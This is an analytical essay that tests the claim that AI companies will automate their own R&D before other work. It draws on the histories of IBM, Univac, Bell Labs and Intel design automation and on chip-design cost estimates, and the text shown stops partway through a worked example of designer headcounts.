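# Industries that automated their own production work first: the historical record and what it suggests about AI companies

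## The claim about AI companies and how past cases can test it

Early self-adoption means that a producer applies its own technology to its own core work before most customers apply it to theirs. Core work is the work that makes the firm's product, such as designing chips at a chip company, writing software at a software company, or training models at an artificial intelligence (AI) company. Payroll, sales and office tasks don't count, so a computer maker that uses its own computers only for payroll is not yet a self-adopter.

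AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Some forecasters expect AI companies to automate this work before most other work in the economy, partly because a producer can use its technology sooner than its customers can. Makers of computers, software, machine tools and telephone exchanges had the same opportunity decades ago, and historians and engineers have recorded a good deal of what they did.

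### Why AI companies might go first

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI R&D "may well be automated before most other work". The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and scientists from two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They give four reasons. The work is mostly digital, so an AI system can do it without a body or a laboratory. Much of it has a clear measure of success. The company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its rivals. And AI companies have more data on their own workflows, and more expertise in them, than anyone else.

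*First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (Stinebrickner-Kauffman, 2025) makes a similar case about engineering jobs generally. It adds that developers can train models on enormous public collections of code, while no such collection exists for the work of event planners, for example.

Some of these reasons apply no matter who makes the technology. Public code, digital work and easy checking would help a bank automate its programmers about as much as they help OpenAI. The producer's own advantages are knowing the workflow from the inside and the prospect of building the next model faster than a competitor. Only these support the idea that AI companies have a head start over their customers, and they are also the part of the argument that evidence from older industries can test most directly.

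The fullest account of the head start comes from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual advantage" for researchers at AI companies. They know the models they build, so they can choose and shape tasks to suit a model's strengths and avoid its weaknesses. They also know their own tasks best when they develop and test a model, so the product tends to suit their work. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Researchers also often start using new models before the public can.

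That last advantage could grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In 12 interviews the reason was competition, since a company that sold such a system would speed up its rivals. In ten, researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power, which a company can use for customers or for its own research. But financial pressure to sell these systems also came up in ten interviews, because AI companies need revenue and investors. A producer might therefore be ahead of its customers because it is more skilled with the product or because it withholds it. A list of who used the technology first would not distinguish between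 these explanations, and only greater skill would show that makers are better adopters.

Motive may also matter. *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short forum post, says that people in other fields may stall when developers need their help to automate their jobs, whereas AI developers accept the risk to their own jobs and automate whatever they can. The post offers no data, but past cases can check its guess about how technical staff behave when the work being automated is their own.

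### The comparison with older tools

Toner and colleagues also report the opposing view, held by some observers, that AI tools are a mundane improvement when used within a process that people still run. These observers compare the tools to modern programming languages, which spared programmers from writing machine code, and to digital spreadsheets, which replaced paper ones. An experienced engineer whom Stinebrickner-Kauffman interviewed took a similar view. In the engineer's account, a new layer of abstraction automates tasks that once took real expertise every 10 or 20 years. Engineers' work then shifts, new complications appear, and things settle down until the next layer arrives.

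None of this denies that producers go early. The sceptics doubt how much follows from it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, goes further and disputes the order in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It argues that a system able to do a researcher's whole job would have to carry long projects through, operate ordinary software and coordinate with people. By the time such a system existed, AI would already have taken over a wide range of more routine jobs. In the essay's worked example, only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 listed tasks looked achievable by abstract reasoning alone. The point about long projects and coordination applies to AI companies better than this example does, because AI researchers don't have to prepare tissue samples.

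The same essay cites past automation as evidence. Libraries of ready-made code, and later coding tools built on language models, had already automated a good part of the programming that research needs, and Epoch AI judged the benefits "rather marginal". The evidence from code libraries still applies, but the evidence from AI coding tools is dated because they have improved a great deal since then.

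Toner and colleagues concluded that watching AI companies closely may not settle the dispute, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a deep limitation, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over a larger share of tasks, the optimists expect the trend to continue, while the sceptics suspect that those were the easy tasks. A case that ended forty years ago leaves less room for such reinterpretation, because we can look up whether the industry overcame the bottleneck. AI may still differ from earlier tools in how much of the work it can take on.

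### Three claims that people run together

The debate contains at least three separate claims:

- Producers use their own product early.
- The product automates the producers' core work before it automates other people's work.
- Automating that work speeds up progress.

Early use, faster work and faster progress are separate claims that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* opens by stating that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, "which is speeding up our work". That sentence claims both early use and faster work, and a reader can easily take it to claim faster progress too. The same document reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but it also acknowledges large remaining gaps in the models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

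People can agree that "recursive self-improvement" has begun and mean different things by it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the phrase for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI development that has become fully autonomous.

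A firm can adopt its own product early without automating more of its own work than its customers' or developing its next product much faster. Suppose a firm designs pocket calculators, and its engineers use the prototypes for their circuit arithmetic a year before any shop sells the calculator. Arithmetic fills only a twentieth of an engineer's week. The rest goes on choosing components, building test boards and waiting for the factory. The bookkeepers who later buy the calculator spend most of the day adding columns of figures, so it automates a far larger share of their work. The next model does not arrive noticeably sooner either. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the engineers would finish only 5% earlier, and they would still have to wait for the factory.

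Computer scientists call the limit on the engineers' speed Amdahl's law. When one part of a process gets faster, the speed of the whole process depends increasingly on the parts that haven't changed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out another gap, between what a technology could automate and what firms do automate. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies keep employing people, because new methods spread slowly or regulation hinders adoption. A historical test of the order of automation therefore has to look at what firms did, since a successful laboratory demonstration is little evidence that firms adopted the technology.

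### One-off gains and sustained feedback

The calculator gave its makers a one-off gain, which speeds up their work once but doesn't keep making it faster. A second model, twice as fast, would save the engineers almost no time, because they would already be spending so little on arithmetic. In sustained feedback, each improved product speeds up the making of the next. Chan and colleagues mention an existing loop of this general kind, in which better computer chips power better chip design tools.

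Even sustained feedback does not guarantee that progress accelerates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that depends on how the level of a technology, *A*, affects the speed at which it improves, d*A*/d*t*. *A* could be the efficiency of the algorithms that train AI models, for example. If a 1% increase in *A* raises d*A*/d*t* by more than 1%, with outside inputs such as staff and computing power held fixed, the growth rate climbs as the technology improves. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. If d*A*/d*t* rises by exactly 1%, growth continues at a constant exponential rate. If it rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls, even though each advance may still help with the next one.

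The last of these outcomes is the usual one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite fall well below the threshold, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. When a loop has several steps, its strength is the product of the responses at each step, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that, for AI to reach the threshold, a one-unit rise on an index of model capability would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

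Chan and colleagues calculate what might happen if AI did all of the R&D. Based on central estimates from past AI research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and within roughly a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now. This assumes that the estimates hold and that no other bottleneck appears. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three research fields behind them, the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade. The result also depends on full automation, while the 9% figure describes companies where people still do part of the work.

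*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the same condition by comparing what each round of improvement yields with what the next requires. Progress accelerates when the yield is greater and slows when it is smaller. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, gives the most useful warning for reading industrial history, which is that gains over a few generations need not imply sustained acceleration, and a large gain in one generation need not shorten the next. Telling a one-off gain from the start of a loop takes evidence from several generations of the product, not just a before-and-after comparison of a single new tool.

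### Four questions for each case

*Who used the technology first?* The first user may have been the producer, a customer, an army or a university. If customers were first, the case is not one of early self-adoption, even if the producer later used the technology heavily. If the producer was first, it matters whether customers could have bought it.

*How long did the producers take to apply the technology to their own core work?* The delay is best measured from when the technology first worked well enough for someone to use it seriously to when the producers used it routinely, beyond a trial, to make their product. A long delay would count against the idea that familiarity with a technology makes its producers quick to adopt it, even if they adopted it before their customers did.

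*What share of the core work did it take over?* Measuring this by output can mislead, because a tool may produce most of a firm's drawings or code yet save only a small part of its engineers' time. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates its gain in productivity. Testing the claim about order also requires the share of the customers' work that the same technology took over, which will be harder to find in many cases.

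*What happened to staff and to the pace of progress?* Falling employment would suggest that the tool replaced people. Growing employment would fit what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", in which further progress keeps demanding new kinds of human work that machines can't yet do, but it would equally fit a firm that was selling more and hiring to keep up. Changes in pace are also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues caution that the data on AI software come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so gains that hardware made possible may be attributed to software. Similarly, if a company doubled its engineering staff while bringing in a new design tool, only the speedup that the extra engineers can't explain should be attributed to the tool.

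## IBM's use of computers to design computers, 1958 to 1981

In December 1958, three IBM engineers published *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958), which described how IBM used its 700-series computers to help design their replacements, the 7000 series. This was an early form of design automation, the use of programs to record, check and produce the design of computers and chips. Chip designers usually call it electronic design automation, or EDA. The paper gave running times and listed drawbacks while the system was still new. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981) described how the system had developed since then. People who built the programs wrote both papers, which give far more detail on how the tools worked than on what IBM saved.

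### Diagrams that nobody could keep accurate

A computer of the 1950s contained thousands of small circuits joined by wires. Engineers recorded the design in logic diagrams, with a block for each circuit and a line for each connection. Draftsmen drew the diagrams, and staff marked later changes on them by hand, much as they had for IBM's older electromechanical products. Case and colleagues wrote that these documents "were the design", since there was no other master record.

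The method broke down with the 701, 702, 704 and 705. Electronic logic was easy to vary, so IBM produced more versions of each machine and more "engineering changes" (modifications to existing designs), some of which applied to computers already installed at customers' sites. In 1958 P. W. Case and R. Simek wrote Engineering Change Control, which recorded the version each product had reached and started the process of installing changes in the field. Case and colleagues call it the first system application of computers in IBM's development work. It did no design work, but IBM saw from it that its existing computers could help with new ones.

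Meanwhile, an IBM research team had started work on drawing logic diagrams by computer, and the company was moving to transistors. The transistor circuits came on a standard set of small cards that plugged into standard panels. Kloomok and colleagues thought this standardisation made automation practical. IBM set up a design automation group under Case.

### How the 1958 system worked

An engineer sketched the logic on a printed form with room for 45 blocks. Clerks then coded the sketch for punching onto cards. The clerks needed no knowledge of circuits and could learn the coding rules in about a week. A computer merged the cards into a master tape, which held the current design and every earlier version. Programs read the tape to check the design against the engineers' rules, print clean diagrams, list the parts and work out the wiring.

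The wiring program planned the 300 to 1,200 connections between card pins on the back of each panel. Engineers did not draw these wires. A line in their diagrams from one block to three others meant only that four pins needed an electrical connection, wherever they were on the panel. The program read the lines from the tape, found the pins for each one, and chose a route that kept the wires short, because long wires delayed signals. It then checked for electrical interference between wires. Where there was too much, it rerouted a wire, substituted a twisted pair or, as a last resort, specified coaxial cable. A typical panel took about 20 minutes on an IBM 704.

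If an engineer added one connection to a finished panel, a fresh run of the program might have produced an entirely different arrangement, forcing technicians to rewire the whole panel. The program therefore also kept the wiring of earlier versions. It compared the existing wires with the new requirements and calculated the smallest set of wires to remove and add.

The slowest step was getting the design into the computer. A person took two and a half to three hours to transcribe and punch each page of diagrams, while the computer took about three minutes to update the tape, check the page and prepare it for printing. At those rates, a machine with 1,000 pages of diagrams, which Kloomok and colleagues treated as typical, would need at least 2,500 hours of clerical work and about 50 hours of computing for these steps. A computer ten times as fast would have saved only about 45 of those hours,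 which is another example of Amdahl's law. Kloomok and colleagues listed the clerical work among the system's main disadvantages.

The engineers still designed the logic. Kloomok and colleagues stated that the computer carried out established procedures under rules the engineers had set, and did not replace their judgement.

### What the engineers gave up

Early users lost flexibility. The programs restricted even trivial things, such as where a block could sit on the page. They also required exact names. When a signal ran from one page to another, people had always matched the two labels despite small differences, but a computer treated them as separate signals. The 1958 checking program ignored spaces, full stops and commas to reduce the problem. Engineers also had to correct details early that they used to leave until late in a project.

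The printed diagrams were unattractive at first. Routing the lines between blocks was harder than expected, and several years passed before programs drew diagrams that began to look as good as a draftsman's. IBM used the early diagrams anyway because they were more accurate and clerks no longer had to record the path of every line.

The programmers made two concessions that probably helped. The printing program left the blocks where the engineer had put them, because the logic would have been hard to follow on a rearranged page. Engineers could also specify a particular pin or wire by hand, and the program would not change it. Case and colleagues present this override as a practical compromise between efficient algorithms and engineers' needs.

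The programmers complained too, because a change in the hardware could make several months of their work obsolete, and the hardware in a development laboratory changed constantly.

### From wiring panels to laying out chips

Case and colleagues divide the period into three generations of technology. Each had its own design automation system, which ran largely on computers from an earlier generation.

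| Typical large machine | Logic circuits | Computers that ran the design programs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 7094 II | 9,000 | IBM 704 and 705 |
| IBM 3033 | 90,000 | IBM 7094 and System/360 |
| IBM 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

The second system, in the 1960s, gave IBM's design engineers logic simulation. A simulator calculates how each circuit would respond to its inputs, so engineers can find mistakes before anyone builds the machine. At first the engineers had to write the test inputs by hand. Later, IBM linked the simulator to the system for writing microcode, the lowest-level instructions of the new computer, and used the microcode to test the design.

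Simulation mattered more once IBM put hundreds of circuits on a single chip, because nobody could repair a finished chip by adding a wire. Some early chip designers still checked their logic by building a prototype out of older parts. The 3081 was the first IBM product to rely on simulation for this. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that simulation caught 84% of the 3081's logic design problems before the hardware existed.

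Testing the manufactured parts was a harder problem. A factory needs a set of inputs that will expose a faulty card or chip. If a part has *n* inputs and *m* storage elements, each holding a 0 or a 1, there are 2^(*n*+*m*) combinations to try. With 20 of each, there are about a trillion, and a tester that tried a million a second would spend almost 13 days on one part. From 1958 an IBM group in Endicott, New York, wrote programs to find a much smaller set that would still expose faults. The most successful program assumed that a particular point in the circuit was stuck at 0 or 1. It traced forward from that point to an output where the fault would show, then backward to find the inputs needed to reveal it.

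This worked well for circuits without storage but poorly for those with storage, whose output also depended on earlier inputs. By 1969 cards had become so complex that engineers often had to add tests by hand, and IBM was about to make its computer designers responsible for testing chips as well.

The solution was to change the computers to suit the program. E. Eichelberger proposed that designers connect the storage elements on each chip into a chain with a pin at either end. Test equipment could then load any values into the chain and read the results back out, so the program only had to generate tests for the logic between the storage elements. Designers had to follow extra rules, but the program could generate tests automatically again. IBM used this method, called level-sensitive scan design, on the 3081.

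Chip layout followed a similar pattern. One IBM program divided the chip into areas and planned each connection as if the chip were empty. It then put all the plans together, moved wires out of overcrowded areas, and repeated the process on a finer grid. On more than 90% of chips, the layout programs completed 96% of the connections in one or two hours of computer time, and engineers added the rest at a screen. But the programs needed chips with a regular grid, which wasted space. In 1973 IBM engineers designed a microprocessor with individually tuned circuits that held four times as much logic as the regular layout allowed, but they had to keep revising the circuits as the layout changed.

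### How strong was the loop?

IBM's computers helped design their successors at least three times in a row, which is the pattern sustained feedback would produce. Case and colleagues write that this use of computers made the growth in complexity possible, and they are probably right that it was necessary. People had already lost control of the paperwork for the 700 series, and it is hard to imagine them managing a machine with 460,000 circuits by the same methods.

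It is much less clear that the loop made progress accelerate. A faster computer did not automatically produce a better design system, because the early programs had the dimensions of particular cards and panels written into them. Programmers had to revise them for each new technology, although later systems were more general. The computing needed for design also grew faster than the computers' power. IBM's programmers recognised early on that the time to simulate faults could rise with the cube of the number of circuits, so ten times as many circuits could require a thousand times as much computing.

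Most importantly, the larger machines depended on advances in semiconductors, which let manufacturers fit more circuits into the same space. Case and colleagues describe design automation as a limit on how much of that density designers could use, and better programs raised the limit. Case and colleagues do not report how long each computer took to design or how many people worked on it, so the growth in circuits cannot be used to measure engineers' productivity.

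Using its own computers for design brought IBM one benefit outside the design office. The design programs were so large for the computers of the time that the programmers invented ways to swap data in and out of memory, and standard routines for input and output, before general-purpose operating systems offered them.

### Was IBM first?

By 1958 other organisations had been using computers in their own work for years:

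- **Census:** The U.S. Census Bureau, in *UNIVAC I*, dates its contract for that computer to March 1951. It soon used the machine to tabulate part of the 1950 population census, and later the whole of the 1954 economic census.
- **Defence and science:** The US Air Force had a UNIVAC at the Pentagon in 1952. Among the uses of its own 701, which it built until 1955, IBM lists rocket engine design and studies of the nitrogen molecule.
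- **Aircraft design:** Aircraft manufacturers bought seven of the 19 701s that IBM made, according to the Computer History Museum. North American Aviation received one in October 1953 and Douglas Aircraft in January 1954. Douglas used its machine for engineering calculations.
- **Payroll and accounts:** General Electric installed a UNIVAC at its appliance factory in Louisville, Kentucky, in January 1954 for payroll and manufacturing. Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park Still an IT Innovator* (2001) treats this as the start of business data processing. Bank of America used IBM's next model, the 702, for its accounts.

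The aircraft makers are the most useful comparison, because designing aircraft was their core work. They were using IBM's computers for it four or five years before IBM had a comparable system for designing computers. The gap is smaller if one counts the checking programs that various IBM laboratories wrote in the mid-1950s. It is about seven years if measured from the Census Bureau's UNIVAC, the first serious use on this list. IBM was early compared with the whole economy, since most firms had no computer in 1958, but not compared with its customers who had one.

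Remington Rand Univac, a rival manufacturer in St. Paul, Minnesota, used computers to design computers before IBM did. *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* (Cray and Kisch, 1956) describes a working system there. Seymour Cray, later famous for his supercomputers, and Kisch presented the paper at a San Francisco conference in February 1956, though a reprint dates it to about 1954. The Computer History Museum's page on chip design tools, *1966*, credits IBM with pioneering design automation in the late 1950s.

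Cray and Kisch's programs ran on a Univac 1103. An engineer wrote the design as a set of equations, one for each building block, and the computer checked them for errors. It could then simulate the planned machine. The engineer used a paper drawing of the control panel to mark which buttons to press, and the computer printed a picture of the panel with a 1 for each light that would be on and a 0 for each that would be off. Other programs assigned positions to the parts and produced the wiring lists. Cray and Kisch estimated that checking a few thousand equations took several hours instead of several weeks. Writing the equations still took weeks or months, and they had made no serious attempt to automate that.

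Univac's engineers therefore had simulation several years before IBM offered it to its own designers. The reason may have been money. Earl Vraa (2009) writes in *Evolution of Mechanized Design, Automated Design, Computer-Aided Design*, a collection of Univac veterans' recollections, that computers were hard to get at the time and that secret government contracts gave Cray's group both the machines and the cash. Once those contracts no longer decided who got a computer, designers had trouble getting time on one, even though they worked for a computer maker. Some years later, the only large Univac 1108 in Vraa's division belonged to the financial controller, who put his own work first and had little interest in the designers' work. It took the engineers years to get full control of one.

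Univac's early lead was also fragile. By 1959 most of the people behind its first design programs had left for a new company, Control Data. They left almost no documentation, and the programmer who took over had to work out what the programs did from the machine code.

### Bell Labs and the first Design Automation Conference

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, started much earlier. Holbrook and Brown (1982), in *A History of Computing Research at Bell Laboratories (1937-1975)*, trace its interest in computing to 1928, when a design department overwhelmed with calculations asked the company's mathematicians for help and got no useful suggestions. In 1937 George Stibitz, a mathematician there, sketched a calculator made of relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. A simplified version entered routine service in January 1940. During the war,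 engineers who designed electrical networks kept it in use from eight in the morning until nine at night, six days a week.

Bell Labs provides a better example of early self-adoption than anything at IBM. Its engineers used their company's own technology to build a machine for their own design work more than a decade before the Census Bureau ordered its UNIVAC. But Bell Labs lost its lead after the war, when managers judged that the people who could have developed electronic computers were needed more urgently on delayed telephone projects. In the early 1950s Bell Labs rented time on the IBM 701 and the Univac, and by April 1958 it had installed an IBM 704.

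Bell Labs was an IBM customer when it automated the design of a computer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, its engineer Pat Pistilli was working on a computer for an anti-missile system, and the computer was large enough to fill several rooms. He wrote a program called BLADES, which ran on an IBM 704, placed small transistor modules on large circuit boards and worked out the wiring between them. IBM's customers could therefore automate computer design at about the same time as IBM, using the same model of computer.

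Pistilli later recalled the results for SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website. Designing a board had taken four or five months, and wiring it by hand took another month. BLADES cut the design time to about a month. Wiring still took a month until Pistilli connected the program to an automatic wiring machine, which reduced it to a day or two. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 1* gives a slightly larger saving in design time, from six months to one.

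Among Pistilli's colleagues, designers feared that the system would obstruct their creativity, and manufacturing staff feared for their jobs. When Pistilli moved to a plant in Denver in 1969, the manufacturing manager greeted him with "I hate computers." Until then the factory had redrawn the layout of every design that Bell Labs sent it. According to Pistilli, the new system made this unnecessary and immediately saved $2 million a year, after which the manager changed his mind. This is one man's account from decades later, but it does not fit the idea that technical staff readily automate their own work, since the designers did not share Pistilli's enthusiasm for automating theirs.

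Pistilli also discussed his work with Joe Behar, a friend doing similar work at IBM. They organised an informal session at a 1962 engineering workshop in Miami, and in 1964 Pistilli and his wife Marie held a workshop that drew more than 130 people. (It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to EEJournal, or in Atlantic City, according to SemiWiki.) It became the annual Design Automation Conference. Rival companies discussed their methods there, although some, such as the chip maker Texas Instruments, regarded their in-house design software as a competitive advantage. At first, large manufacturers wrote nearly all of this software for themselves, and the conference did not hold a formal exhibition for companies that sold it until 1984.

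## Chip design software since 1980

At the end of the 1970s, factories could put more transistors on a chip than designers could lay out. According to *VLSI Design Methodology* (Lattin, 1979), a designer drawing a chip's layout completed five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections. Lattin, who worked at Intel, expected a 1982 microprocessor to have well over 100,000 transistors. At that pace, such a chip would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

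Lattin's remedy was to repeat parts of the design, since a designer can draw one memory cell and copy it thousands of times. He measured repetition by dividing the number of transistors on a chip by the number that designers had drawn. Intel's 8080 scored 1.06, meaning that designers had drawn almost every transistor individually, and the later 8086 scored 4.4. With a score between 10 and 20, the 1982 chip would need about 5 person-years of layout instead of 60.

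Intel's 80286 processor, released in 1982, had 134,000 transistors, and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. Repeating circuitry within a chip helped engineers design at this scale, but by then software was also doing several steps that they had done by hand.

### From a written description to a finished chip

Engineers now begin designing a chip by describing what it should do in register-transfer level (RTL) code. The code looks like a computer program and specifies what each register, a small store for a number, should hold after each tick of the chip's clock. For a counter, an engineer might write that the register returns to zero when a reset signal arrives and otherwise goes up by one.

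A logic synthesis program turns this description into a network of gates, the simple circuits that combine 0s and 1s. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells with known sizes and delays, and looks for simpler networks that give the same result. For example, it can replace "(A and B) or (A and C)" with "A and (B or C)", which takes two gates instead of three.

A placement program then finds a position for each cell, mainly by trying to keep the wires short. TimberWolf, which Intel used in the 1980s, did this by simulated annealing. It moved cells at random and kept the changes that improved the layout. Early in a run it also kept many changes that made the layout worse, because a program that accepts only improvements tends to get stuck on a mediocre arrangement. After placement, a routing program draws the wires.

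Engineers check the design throughout. They run test programs on a simulation of the RTL code, and they use equivalence checking to prove mathematically that the gates do what the code specifies. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to find signals that would arrive too late for the next clock tick. Other programs check the layout against the factory's rules.

IBM and Intel, whose engineers have left the most detailed accounts, automated the main steps at roughly these dates:

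| Step | IBM | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour written down before the gates | 3081, late 1970s | 80286, released 1982 |
| Static timing analysis | 3081, late 1970s | 386, released 1985 |
| Logic synthesis | First production use in 1982 | Control logic of the 386 |
| Equivalence checking | Production use by 1982 | Pentium, released 1993 |

Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (2010) that Intel's engineers had no planned order and automated whichever task had become too painful to do the old way. They usually automated the checking of a step well before the step itself.

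In the mid-1970s Intel wrote a logic simulator for the 8086, but its standard gates did not match the designers' ingenious circuits, and it gave them many irrelevant warnings. For the 8087, a companion chip for arithmetic, engineers wrote a program that imitated circuits they had already drawn. With the 80286, they began writing the program first and drawing the circuits from it, still by hand.

### Logic synthesis at IBM

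John Darringer, a researcher at IBM, began working on logic synthesis in about 1978, a project he described in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010). For the 3081 mainframe, IBM's designers had to specify each chip twice, first as flowcharts of its behaviour and then as a list of connected gates. A program then proved that the two versions matched. The designers complained that they were designing the machine twice, and Darringer wondered why a program couldn't produce the second version from the first.

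Managers told him that many people had tried and that it couldn't be done. Earlier programs had reduced each circuit to two layers of gates, which mathematicians knew how to simplify, but IBM's circuits were often 20 or 30 layers deep and became enormous when reduced to two. For example, a chain of 19 two-input gates can detect whether an odd number of 20 inputs are 1, while the standard two-layer form needs 524,288 separate terms.

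Darringer's team borrowed a method from compilers, the programs that translate written code into machine instructions. Their program made many small substitutions that each left the circuit's behaviour unchanged. The team gave up on finding the best possible design, and they point out that designs made by hand weren't optimal either.

The team tried the program on three chips that IBM engineers had already designed. For one chip, the program's design used one fewer circuit than the engineer's. The engineer didn't believe it and went through all 20 or 25 pages of diagrams, complaining that the computer's names and layout made them unreadable. He eventually agreed that the design was correct. Darringer concedes that his team had spent far more time on the chip than the engineer had.

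A manager with a late project had 100 chips to design and too few people, so he decided to risk using the synthesis program. Darringer's team visited every week to fix problems, and engineers demanded to know why the program was generating "this junk". It eventually produced 96 of the 100 chips automatically. By the late 1980s, all of IBM's chips went through synthesis, although engineers sometimes corrected the results by hand.

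The software therefore took three or four years to go from the start of the project to production, and most of a decade to reach general use. Although IBM had written the software and employed the people who would use it, its central tools group spent about two years on its own version before adopting the researchers' program.

The computer's share of the work sometimes shrank. In the mid-1990s IBM hired specialists to lay out circuits by hand because it feared that automated designs were slower than they could be. Darringer reported that by 2010 better synthesis programs were replacing much of this handwork.

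### Logic synthesis at Intel

Intel got logic synthesis from the University of California, Berkeley. When work on the 386 began in 1982, the head of Intel's microprocessor division wanted a new processor every two years and thought only new tools would make this possible. Intel funded the Berkeley research and hired one of its leaders, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, as a consultant. The synthesis software was so new that other research groups at Berkeley didn't have it yet.

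On the 386, Intel used it only for the control logic, the irregular circuits that direct the rest of the chip. Engineers still designed the arithmetic circuits by hand, because speed and density mattered most there. The 486 had more than four times as many transistors, and Intel doubted that it could find, train or manage enough people to design it the old way. Its engineers decided to go from RTL code to finished layout without drawing the control circuits. Gene Hill, who ran microprocessor development, asked whether code written by students was reliable enough. He then chose not to develop a conservative design in parallel and gave 15 of his own job openings to the tools group. The design team eventually had about 100 people.

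Many designers disliked the new methods because they had to give up favourite tricks and control over details so that the computer could check and generate more of the design. Agreeing on a shared library of cells became one of the most political jobs at Intel, since each project wanted its own. During the Pentium project, layout staff had a new editor that could handle whole components, but they kept placing individual shapes. After they received some basic training and a few extra tools, their output tripled within weeks.

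These accounts come from the people who built or promoted the tools, who are our only source for what the sceptics thought. But people at both companies described resistance among highly technical staff, as Pistilli did at Bell Labs. Managers at both companies took the risk when they couldn't find enough designers for a project.

### Tools from outside suppliers

Around 1980, chip makers still ran their own design software on mainframes. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advanced CAD tools and the shift to the EWS* describes how specialist suppliers then entered the market. Mentor Graphics, Daisy and Valid Logic sold systems for drawing and simulating circuits. In 1983 ECAD introduced Dracula, which checked layouts, and Tangent Systems' software for automatic placement and routing began to spread in 1985.

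Berkeley helped by giving its programs away. Intel gradually replaced some of its own tools with commercial ones but kept its in-house language for describing chips until 2005. IBM still relied mostly on internal software in 2010. The software suppliers remained small beside their customers. Their revenue has been steady at just over 2% of chip sales (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016, *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*).

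The change makes it harder to say who is using their own technology. A tool supplier's core work is writing software, and a program that places gates on a chip doesn't help the supplier write the next version. A chip maker uses the program for its core work, but its rivals can use the same program. Better chips still lead to better design tools, but the loop passes through several companies, and no single producer gets a head start.

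Even before the suppliers took over, Intel relied on a competitor of sorts for the computers it used to design chips. It designed the 386 on IBM mainframes, ending with a 3081, the machine IBM had designed with its own automated methods. Intel's engineers moved to desktop workstations only late in the 486 project. They were keen to design the 486 on machines with 386 processors, and the Pentium on machines with 486s. By then Intel had been selling microprocessors for well over a decade, so it was no earlier than its customers in using them for serious work.

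### The effect on cost and labour

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of a joint industry forecast, gives the best-known estimate of what design software saved. It puts the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser in 2001 at about $15 million, compared with $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993.

The chip had 3 million gates. At the 2001 rate of 91,000 gates a year per designer, it needed about 33 designer-years, and at the 1990 rate of 4,000 it would have needed 750. By the roadmap's assumptions, a designer and the associated software cost roughly $460,000 a year in 2001. Multiplying this by the designer-years gives totals close to both published figures. The $342 million is therefore what it would have cost to design a 2001 chip with 1990 methods. A company would have made a simpler chip rather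 than pay that much.

The roadmap attributes the growth in output to five changes:

| Year | Change | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing software | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who work across several levels of the design | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
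| 2001 | Linked software from RTL code to layout | 91,000 |

Reusing existing blocks raised output about sixfold, while the other three changes together raised it less than fourfold. Lattin's advice to avoid drawing things twice was still useful twenty years later. Software makes reuse much easier, but reusing a circuit doesn't automate the work of inventing a new one.

These estimates are also very rough. A Japanese working group estimated the 1999 output of new logic at 360,000 gates per designer, more than six times the roadmap's figure for that year.

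Kahng and colleagues describe a later version of the model with a similar gap. In it, a 2013 chip for portable devices costs $45.4 million to design, but would cost $1 billion without the advances in design methods since 2000. Design costs had therefore kept rising despite the better tools, although the two versions describe different products.

The same roadmap gives the growth in designers' output as 32.8% a year from 1990 to 2001. Intel's engineers recall that the number of transistors available on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 41.4% a year. Suppose that a company needs 100 designers for its newest chip, that it always uses all the available transistors, and that it allows the same time for each design. Ten years later:

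- The chip has 2^5 = 32 times as many transistors.
- Each designer produces 1.328^10 ≈ 17 times as much.
- The company needs 100 × 32/17 ≈ 188 designers.

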